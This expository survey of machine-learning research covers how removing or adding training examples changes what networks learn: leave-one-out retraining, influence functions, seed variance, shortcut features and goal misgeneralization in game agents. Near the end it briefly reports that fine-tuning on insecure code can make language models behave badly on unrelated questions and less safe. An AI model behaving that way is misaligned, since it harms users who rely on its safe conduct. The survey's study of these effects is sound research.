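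In the late phase, the two close points determine the boundary. They are the support vectors, and because they mirror each other, turning the line either way would bring it closer to one of them. A leaky ReLU neuron with a positive outgoing weight halves the scores of minus points, so ε must be small enough that the close points still have the smallest scores. Neurons with a negative outgoing weight can't catch up, because they gain at most half as much as the others from the two close points.

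The proof depends on (200, 0), even though the point would be irrelevant under both the margin and volume views, since it is not a support vector and excludes no zero-error direction of the single neuron. Replacing it with two hundred copies of (1, 0) would also work, because the conditions of the general theorem behind this result depend on sums over the training points.

Lyu and colleagues also ran gradient descent with small steps on a data set with three such points, and the network's boundary was straight. But the general theorem applies only if the far point is very far away. In the six-point example, H must exceed about 193, while none of the original points is more than 6.4 from the origin. The required H grows as the data spread further sideways and as ε shrinks. It also grows without limit as the leaky ReLU approaches an ordinary ReLU, so the theorem does not cover ReLU networks.

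### Retraining without one example

Researchers can measure a point's effect on a larger network by leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the point and training again from scratch. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, used this to find out how often the prediction for one person depends on whether someone else was in the training set. For each of five data sets, including credit records, census data and pictures of clothes, they trained a network on the full training set and then retrained it 100 times, each time without a different, randomly chosen example. (On a set of face photographs, they retrained it 50 times.) They kept the starting weights the same and switched off the sources of randomness in the graphics processor.

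Every removal changed the predicted label of at least one other data point. Over 100 removals, about 7 per cent of the points in the German Credit data set and about 10 per cent in the Adult census data set changed label at least once. A typical single removal has a smaller effect, but some had large ones. Removing one 39-year-old man from the census data changed 603 predictions, about 2 per cent of the data set. One of these was for a 51-year-old woman with a different education and occupation, whom the original network had placed in the high-income class with a confidence of 0.87.

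The network that judged whether two face photographs showed the same person was much less stable. About 77 per cent of its predictions changed at least once. This figure is harder to interpret because the program still paired the photographs at random during training.

More training data did not clearly reduce the share of affected points. The share was almost the same for Fashion-MNIST, with 60,000 training images, and German Credit, with 800 training records. But the inputs and networks also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

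Black and Fredrikson repeated the procedure with linear models to check whether the data alone caused the instability. Far fewer predictions changed, except on the face photographs, for which a linear model is unsuitable. On all the data sets except Fashion-MNIST, the linear model's confidence on the affected points had been within 10 percentage points of 50%. The deeper networks had made confident predictions on many of their affected points.

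Slightly rotating a straight boundary changes labels only near the boundary, whereas a deep network's boundary can change in one place and not in another. In a two-dimensional illustration with random labels, removing one training point hardly changed the boundary of a network with three hidden layers near that point, but clearly shifted it elsewhere and changed the predicted label of one distant point.

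Removing a training point can change the predictions on other points, so checking only the removed point can miss the effect. A common definition of stability compares the error on an example with and without that example in the training set. Black and Fredrikson construct a learning rule for three points that is perfectly stable in this sense, although the label it predicts for each point can change when one of the other points is removed.

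They chose the removed examples at random, so their results show how often single examples matter, but not which kinds matter most. A test of the rankings would have to remove examples with small correct-side scores, examples with large inputs, and examples that random zero-error networks often misclassify, then compare how far the boundary moves in each case.

### Predicting the effect without retraining

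Retraining once for every example takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use influence functions to estimate the effect of removing an example. The method calculates how fast the best network weights would change if the example counted slightly less in the loss, then assumes they keep changing at that rate until the example no longer counts. If g is the gradient of the example's loss and M is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, both at the trained weights w, the estimated new weights are w + M⁻¹g. This assumes that the loss has a single minimum at finite weights and that training has reached it.

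The logistic loss has no such minimum on separable data, but a penalty on large weights creates one. If we add 0.005 times the squared length of the weight vector to the total loss in the three-point example, the single neuron's weights settle at about (3.76, 0.27), 4.1 degrees from the first axis. The table compares the estimated effect of each removal with the exact one.

| Point removed | Turn estimated by the influence function | Actual turn after retraining |
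|---|---|---|
| (−2, −6) | 0.05° | 0.05° |
| (1, 4) | 2.8° | 7.7° |
| (1, −1) | 4.3° | 72° |

The influence function ranks the points correctly but underestimates the largest turn by a factor of about 17. It predicts that the neuron would still label (1, −1) plus without that point, but retraining changes the label to minus. The estimate fails because removing one of three points changes the loss too much for a straight-line extrapolation. The error isn't due to chance in retraining, since there is no randomness here and the loss has a single minimum.

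When there are many training points, removing one is a much smaller change. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) estimated how removing individual points would change the test loss, and compared those estimates with the results of actual retraining. The model was logistic regression, which has no hidden neurons, trained on 55,000 MNIST digits. The estimates closely matched the actual changes.

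Networks with hidden layers are harder to predict. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small networks such as LeNet but often wrong for very deep and wide ones. Accuracy also depended strongly on the weight penalty and the choice of test point. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined those experiments because the reason for the failures remained unclear.

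Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed explanation in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They removed 20 examples, one at a time, from the training sets of several networks and compared the estimated changes in test loss with the actual ones. For a small fully connected network trained on a tenth of MNIST and retrained from its original starting weights, the correlation was −0.55 and the rank correlation was 0.01. With only 20 removals, a few extreme values could produce the negative figure, but neither figure suggests that the estimates have any predictive value. Retraining from the already trained weights gave a correlation of 0.22 and a rank correlation of 0.35.

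Influence functions also did badly on LeNet, with correlations of −0.19 and 0.12 for retraining from scratch. This seems to contradict the 2020 result, but Bae and colleagues point out that earlier tests used strong weight penalties or trained the network until it converged, both of which bring retraining closer to the conditions that influence functions assume.

They traced most of the mismatch to three differences in what the two methods measure:

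- Retraining starts from the original starting weights and can end at a different solution, while an influence function starts from the trained weights.
- To keep the calculation stable, influence functions usually include a term that holds the new weights close to the old ones.
- Training often stops before it reaches a minimum, so part of the change after further training comes from fitting the remaining examples better.

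The straight-line extrapolation and the approximate matrix calculation contributed much less to the error. But in the three-point example, the extrapolation causes the whole error. The larger experiments removed one example from thousands, so they don't show that extrapolation is accurate with only a few points.

Bae and colleagues then defined a comparison that matches what influence functions compute. Starting from the trained network, they raised the loss on one example while penalising changes to the weights and to the predictions on the training set. For the small fully connected network, the influence estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the result. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually have in mind, and are not inherently fragile.

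Asking how a trained network responds locally to one example can be useful, for example when searching for mislabelled examples. But only retraining without the example reliably shows which boundary the network would have found, and even then the comparison has to account for the random seed.

### Separating the example from the seed

Black and Fredrikson also trained 100 networks that differed only in their seed and counted changed predictions as they had for removals. Changing the seed affected more points than removing examples on Fashion-MNIST and German Credit, but fewer on Adult and a set of brain recordings used to detect seizures. The two effects are similar in size, so a changed prediction after a single retraining run is weak evidence that the removed example matters.

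Fixing the seed does not fully solve this problem. Removing an example usually also changes which of the remaining examples share a batch, so training takes a different path even if the removed example was uninformative. A fixed-seed experiment shows that the removal changed the outcome of that run, but not that it would generally change the outcome.

The definition of leave-one-out unfairness avoids this difficulty. For a given input, it compares each label's probability, taken over all the random choices in training, with and without a training example, and takes the largest difference for any example. In the experiments, each training set had only one run per seed, so every probability was 0 or 1. Suppose an input gets the label plus in 70 per cent of runs whether or not a certain example is present. By the definition, removing that example has no effect, but two independent runs would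 still disagree about the input 42 per cent of the time.

Randomness can also hide a real effect. With very small starting weights and five neurons with a positive outgoing weight, the three-point ReLU network fails to learn (1, −1) for about 17 per cent of seeds. Without that point in the training set, the network labels it minus. Removing the point therefore lowers the probability that the network labels it plus by 83 percentage points, but an experimenter who tried only one of the failing seeds would see no change. About 90 seeds are enough to estimate the effect with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

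Measuring a smaller effect takes far more training runs. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the number of networks needed to estimate the effect of removing one example to within σ grows at least as fast as 1/σ². If an input is about equally likely to get either label, measuring a change in that probability with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes about 5,000 runs with the example and 5,000 without it. Training that many networks is practical if each has only a few neurons, but not if they are large.

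More recent work accounts for the randomness of training when estimating an example's influence. *f-INE* (2025) found that existing influence scores were inconsistent across random seeds, so an example that seems unimportant in one run may matter in the next. It replaces the single score with a statistical test that compares two distributions of how closely the gradients of training and test examples agree, one with the example in the training set and one without it.

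The same problem affects machine unlearning, which tries to remove an example's influence from a trained network without retraining it from scratch. Researchers often repeat the unlearning step with several seeds but start from a single trained network. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) tested image classifiers with 75 training seeds for each estimate and ten unlearning seeds for each trained network. Its results show that using a single training seed can misrepresent how well a method works, even with the architecture and data set fixed. Repeating only the unlearning step can't correct for this, and some methods return the same network every time they start from the same trained one.

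## How many added examples it takes to change the learned rule

Removing the point (1, −1) turned the single neuron's limiting boundary by 76 degrees, so one counterexample was enough to change its rule. Counterexamples are usually rare in a training set of thousands. Whether one still changes the rule there depends on how many other points there are, how long training lasts, and whether the network can fit exceptions separately.

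### One counterexample among two thousand points

Suppose the training set contains 1,000 copies each of (1, 4), labelled plus, and (−2, −6), labelled minus, but only one copy of (1, −1), labelled plus. The maximum-margin direction stays at 0 degrees despite the copies. Gradient flow on the total loss, starting from zero weights, classifies (1, −1) correctly after about 1.6 units of time. With a million copies of each of the two original points, this takes about 2.5 units.

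The majority has so little effect because points with large correct-side scores barely change the weights. Once their scores exceed about 7.6, a thousand such points together change the weights less than one misclassified point does. But software usually averages the loss over the training points, which multiplies these training times by the number of points, giving about 3,200 and 5 million units. A training run of fixed length can therefore end before a rare counterexample has much effect.

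The neuron takes far longer to approach the new rule than to label the counterexample correctly. The second weight now settles at ln(4,000)/5, or 1.66, instead of 0.277, so the first weight has to reach about 18 before the direction is within 5.3 degrees of its limit. Training on the total loss takes about 9 million units of time to reach that point, compared with 12 with one copy of each point. After 100 units, the neuron labels all 2,001 points correctly, but its boundary is still about 14 degrees from the first-coordinate rule's boundary.

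### From stored points to a general trend

A single neuron has only one direction, so it can't fit a point as an exception to its rule. A wide network can, but Boursier and Flammarion found that it may stop doing so as the training set grows. In their regression task, each target is a linear function of a d-dimensional input plus random noise. A sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network can fit every noisy target exactly. They prove that training from very small starting weights instead approaches the least-squares linear fit once the number of training points, n, exceeds roughly d³ ln d, however wide the network is.

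This happens because, during early alignment, each neuron turns towards a direction set by the points it is active on. If the inputs are all at right angles to one another, which requires n ≤ d, a push along one input doesn't change the neuron's response to the others. Each set of active points can then have its own direction, so there can be about 2ⁿ directions. For example, three such inputs with positive targets allow seven directions, one for each non-empty set. With so many directions, the network can still fit points individually, although Boursier and Flammarion say it is an open problem how this variety survives until the end of training.

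With many points, the average push on a neuron hardly depends on which points were sampled. For n points in d dimensions, it differs from its expected value by at most about √(d ln n / n), ignoring constants, for all neuron directions at once. In the task studied, only two directions remain, one close to the true slope and one opposite. All neurons with a positive outgoing weight then act as a single neuron, which ends up fitting half of the points by least squares. The neurons with a negative outgoing weight do the same for the other half. The two slopes are nearly equal, so the result is almost a straight line, and no neurons are left to fit the noise in individual points.

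The proof excludes inputs close to the border between the two halves and requires large outgoing weights at the start. Boursier and Flammarion dropped both conditions in their simulations, which used 10,000 hidden neurons, five-dimensional inputs and 8 million training steps. The network fitted the noise when trained on up to about 3,000 points and resembled the least-squares line when trained on more. The share of neurons poorly aligned with the least-squares direction (a cosine below 0.9) fell from 69 per cent with 500 points to 9 per cent with 5,000. When they continued training one network with ever smaller steps, its training loss barely changed, so its failure to fit the noise was not due to large steps.

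In ten dimensions, the network stopped fitting every point at about 10,000 points but came close to the least-squares line only at about 80,000. These numbers are 3 and 27 times the five-dimensional threshold, whereas d³ ln d grows by a factor of 11 from five dimensions to ten. The simulations therefore support a threshold that rises steeply with dimension, but not a particular formula. Boursier and Flammarion note that networks often do fit all their training points in classification, so the result may not carry over to it.

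In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined what small networks had stored. Each input had 10,000 features, of which about ten were active at a time. The network compressed each input into two numbers and then reconstructed the input from them. It could not do this well for all inputs, so training determined what information it kept.

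With few training examples, the network represented each one as a separate direction in the plane, and the directions formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. With many examples, it represented five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely left out the rest. With an intermediate number, the arrangement was irregular, and the loss on new inputs was higher than with fewer examples. Adding data can therefore raise the loss before lowering it. In other tests, a strong enough penalty on large weights removed this rise.

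The irregular stage ran from about 700 to 5,000 examples. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who repeated the experiment, found it between about 100 and 20,000 examples and could not explain the difference. He varied how rare the features were and found that networks switched to general features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set. Changing the weight penalty did not affect when they switched.

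Jermyn also worked out when a network does better to store a repeated example than to learn a general feature. Let T be the number of training examples, N the number of features and q the probability that a feature is active. Learning one feature helps in about Tq examples. Storing an example that appears R times helps with its Nq active features each time, or RNq in all. Storing it is therefore better when R is greater than about T/N. With 30,000 examples and 10,000 features, the threshold is three copies, and in one such run an example with five copies took the place of one of the five general features. Repetition therefore changed what this network stored, although it didn't change the limiting direction of the single neuron.

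### Why a better solution can wait for more data

A solution that generalises well may already fit a small training set, even if training doesn't find it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* tests whether the volume hypothesis, which concerns how much of weight space each solution takes up, can explain this. The researchers trained networks on training sets of different sizes, then measured the volume around each network using the loss on a small set. They moved from each network in 500 random directions through weight space and recorded the distance r at which the loss passed a threshold, usually 0.1. The volume is proportional to the average of rᵏ, where k is the number of weights. Because k is so large, the largest distance dominates the average.

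On MNIST, networks trained on only 60 images occupied a larger volume in the 60-image loss landscape than networks trained on all 60,000, although both fitted those 60 images. But one type of fully connected network scored 67.5 per cent on test images after training on 60 images and 97.7 per cent after training on all 60,000. CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. A convolutional network scored 23.0 per cent with a thousandth of the data and 75.5 per cent with all of it, and at each dataset size, training found a solution with a larger volume than the solutions found with more data.

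The single neuron shows how added data can reverse this order. With two training points, the neuron at 76 degrees can turn more than 85 degrees either way without making an error, while the neuron at 0 degrees can turn only 14 degrees one way. The third point rules out the neuron at 76 degrees and leaves the one at 0 degrees with the same 14 degrees. That better solution becomes the preferred one because the data eliminated the solution with more room.

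*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* likewise found that almost all volumes shrank as data were added, and that the ones that had been largest shrank faster. For the fully connected MNIST network, the largest distance r fell roughly as the number of training images to the power −0.18, so a thousandfold increase in data reduces r to 28 per cent of its earlier value. In a network with 10,000 weights, this would shrink the volume by a factor of about 10⁵⁵⁰⁰. Adding wrongly labelled images shrank volumes more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones.

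Two tasks were exceptions to the pattern, the swiss roll (a set of points arranged in a two-dimensional spiral) and arithmetic with remainders modulo 97. On these tasks, networks trained on enough data did not always have the largest volume in their own landscape, and volumes varied about as much between seeds as between training-set sizes. The researchers suggest that many small solutions could take up more space in total than a few large ones. This explanation is possible, but the method can't confirm it because it measures the space around one network at a time and reaches only weights connected to that network by a straight line of low loss.

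### What share of counterexamples is enough

More examples of the same kind may never distinguish between two rules that give all of them the same labels. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) therefore kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share of counterexamples. Their networks read sequences of ten numbers. At first, a shortcut (checking for the number 2) predicted the label as well as the correct rule did. The researchers then replaced between 0.1 and 50 per cent of the 200,000 training sequences with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but had the opposite label.

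One study measured how easy each feature was to extract by the number of bits needed to send its values to someone who already has the inputs. A feature that a network learns quickly needs few bits. The shortcut needed about 400. When the correct rule was "the sequence contains a 1", which needed about 300 bits, 200 counterexamples to the shortcut, or 0.1 per cent of the training sequences, brought the error to zero. When the rule was "the first number equals the last", which needed about 400,000 bits, networks kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large share of the training data.

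Lovering and colleagues repeated the test with language models already pretrained on large amounts of text. They fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on 2,000 sentences to recognise grammatical ones. In one task, the correct rule was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was that grammatical sentences begin with certain words, such as "often". For each of 20 combinations of rule and shortcut, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model became almost perfect.

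Models needed a smaller share of counterexamples when the correct rule was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation between this relative ease and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the correct rule was the easier one, models could learn it without any counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that extractability causes this difference. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the test to fine-tuning by reward and finds that it also favors features that are easier to extract.

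A small share of added examples can also be enough to change the rule learned by a network that acts in a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game where the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, agents usually ran past it to the end of the level.

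Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this behaviour, and higher shares reduced it further. But 2 per cent of a large training set can be many examples. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained its agent on 100,000 levels, and 2 per cent of those would be 2,000 counterexamples. The earlier experiment also doesn't show what happens between zero and 2 per cent.

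The effect of counterexamples depends on how much they differ from the usual cases, as well as on their number. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the reward, a piece of cheese, at random within a region in the upper right corner. Agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, presumably because the corner was still a good guide to where the cheese was. In CoinRun, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

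*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images, using images in which a familiar shortcut gives the wrong answer. Fine-tuning on a larger share of such images made the models more accurate on images with shortcuts that were absent from the fine-tuning set, but less accurate on ordinary images.

### Mixed data and divided seeds

Examples can change the rule a network learns without contradicting the old one. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For example, "the dog that can bark will run" becomes "will the dog that can bark run?" The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, "will", to the front. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "can". Both rules gave the same answer on every training question, so none of those questions contradicted the simpler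 rule. The rules gave different answers on the test questions.

The models were also trained to repeat statements unchanged. Some of these statements had a clause that interrupts the main clause, as "that can bark" does. When none of the statements had such a clause, models from all 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule for questions. When all of them did, models strongly favoured the correct rule. Qin and colleagues' explanation is that, to predict the next word after the interruption, a model has to track which verb belongs to which subject, and that representing sentence structure does this more efficiently than representing neighbouring words.

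They then mixed interrupted and uninterrupted statements in different proportions. Every model still answered the ambiguous questions perfectly, but results on the test questions varied by seed. Some runs settled on one rule and scored either 100 or 0 per cent, while others switched between the two rules throughout training. When one kind of statement dominated, most runs learned the corresponding rule. With a mixture, such as 10 per cent uninterrupted statements, the stable runs split between the two rules.

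An average over seeds would hide this split. If 30 of 50 runs score 100 per cent and 20 score zero, the average is 60 per cent, although no run scores near that. As the mixture changes, the average can rise smoothly even though each stable run follows one rule or the other. Researchers therefore need results from individual runs at many closely spaced mixtures to tell whether a switch is gradual.

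Some switches are gradual, even within a run. In Boursier and Flammarion's simulations, the network moved towards the least-squares line over a wide range of training-set sizes, and the transition was even slower when the true function had several bends. In the toy networks of Henighan and colleagues, general features appeared suddenly as the training set grew, but only after a long irregular stage. In that stage, some networks learned general features but lost them by the end of training.

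### Small fine-tuning sets

A pretrained network already contains many features, so a few examples can have large effects. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) fine-tuned language models on between 60 and at least 1,920 examples and tested their knowledge. Performance peaked at 240 examples and often declined significantly with more. At 1,920, it depended strongly on how well the model could already recall the facts in the training data before fine-tuning. These tests measured knowledge, not which of two rules a model learned, but they show that adding examples can help up to a point and then hurt.

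*DataRx* (2026) reports that when a model becomes less safe after fine-tuning on an ordinary task, a small number of safety examples can counteract the change. One explanation it offers is that fine-tuning mainly changes how a model behaves and leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a few good examples can move the limits of what the model will do. The paper leaves testing this explanation to future research.

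The same fine-tuning set can also have opposite effects on different versions of one model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took copies of a model from several stages of pretraining and fine-tuned them on insecure code. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In this study, it made some copies measurably worse and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly during pretraining. A count of added examples is therefore of little use without specifying the exact model they were added to.

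### A changed rule or stored exceptions

A network can classify the counterexamples correctly without having learned the intended rule. The three-point ReLU network mostly departs from the first-coordinate rule in the upper left quadrant but follows it throughout the lower right quadrant, which contains the counterexample (1, −1). It would therefore score perfectly on a test made up of inputs similar to the counterexample.

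The counterexamples used by Lovering and colleagues leave a similar gap. They all contain the shortcut without the correct feature, so a network could fit the training set with the rule "plus if both features are present". Ruling this out requires testing on inputs that have the correct feature without the shortcut. The experiments with number sequences included such inputs, and the networks did not always handle them correctly, even when they could recognise the feature in sequences that also contained the shortcut. The language-model tests left out inputs of this kind because such sentences were often hard to construct. An almost perfect score in those tests therefore shows that a model no longer relies on the shortcut alone, but not that it ignores the shortcut.

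Chance successes can also be misleading. In *CoinRun*, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end collected 59.13 per cent of coins placed elsewhere. A player that ignored the coin and moved right with random jumps collected about 55.5 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding obstacles. Langosco and colleagues also compared their agents with a player that could not see the coin.

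The researchers found that even one agent can contain two rules. One part of each agent chose actions, and another estimated future reward. The estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on it. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The part that chose actions had learned to go right, while the other part had learned to value the wall. Ordinary levels can't distinguish these rules because both lead to the same place.

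Testing a network on held-out counterexamples is a more direct way to check whether it has only memorized the ones it was trained on. If it has, it should do no better on new counterexamples than before. Shah and colleagues' networks with a noisy linear feature came close to this, since their fit to the uninformative training points did not carry over to new ones. By contrast, the agents that found coins anywhere after training on the last fifth of the level must have learned more than a list of positions. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* includes a stricter test, in which a model sees inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function and must then describe in words what the function does. Here too, whether fine-tuning led to this ability varied between stages of pretraining.

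Looking inside the network can help, but the results can be hard to interpret. Chris Olah, who worked on the Anthropic study, measured how much each MNIST training image had its own direction in a network with 512 hidden neurons. A few images scored almost 100 times as high as typical ones, and these tended to be strangely drawn digits. Olah finds it tempting to treat them as stored exceptions but considers the evidence far from conclusive.

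A network may also keep a trace of the old shortcut without still using it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) examined models trained on data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Some shortcuts remained easy to read from the models' internal representations. According to the paper, such features combine with others to determine the correct answer, as the word "not" does in a film review, so a network that has learned the correct rule still has to represent them.
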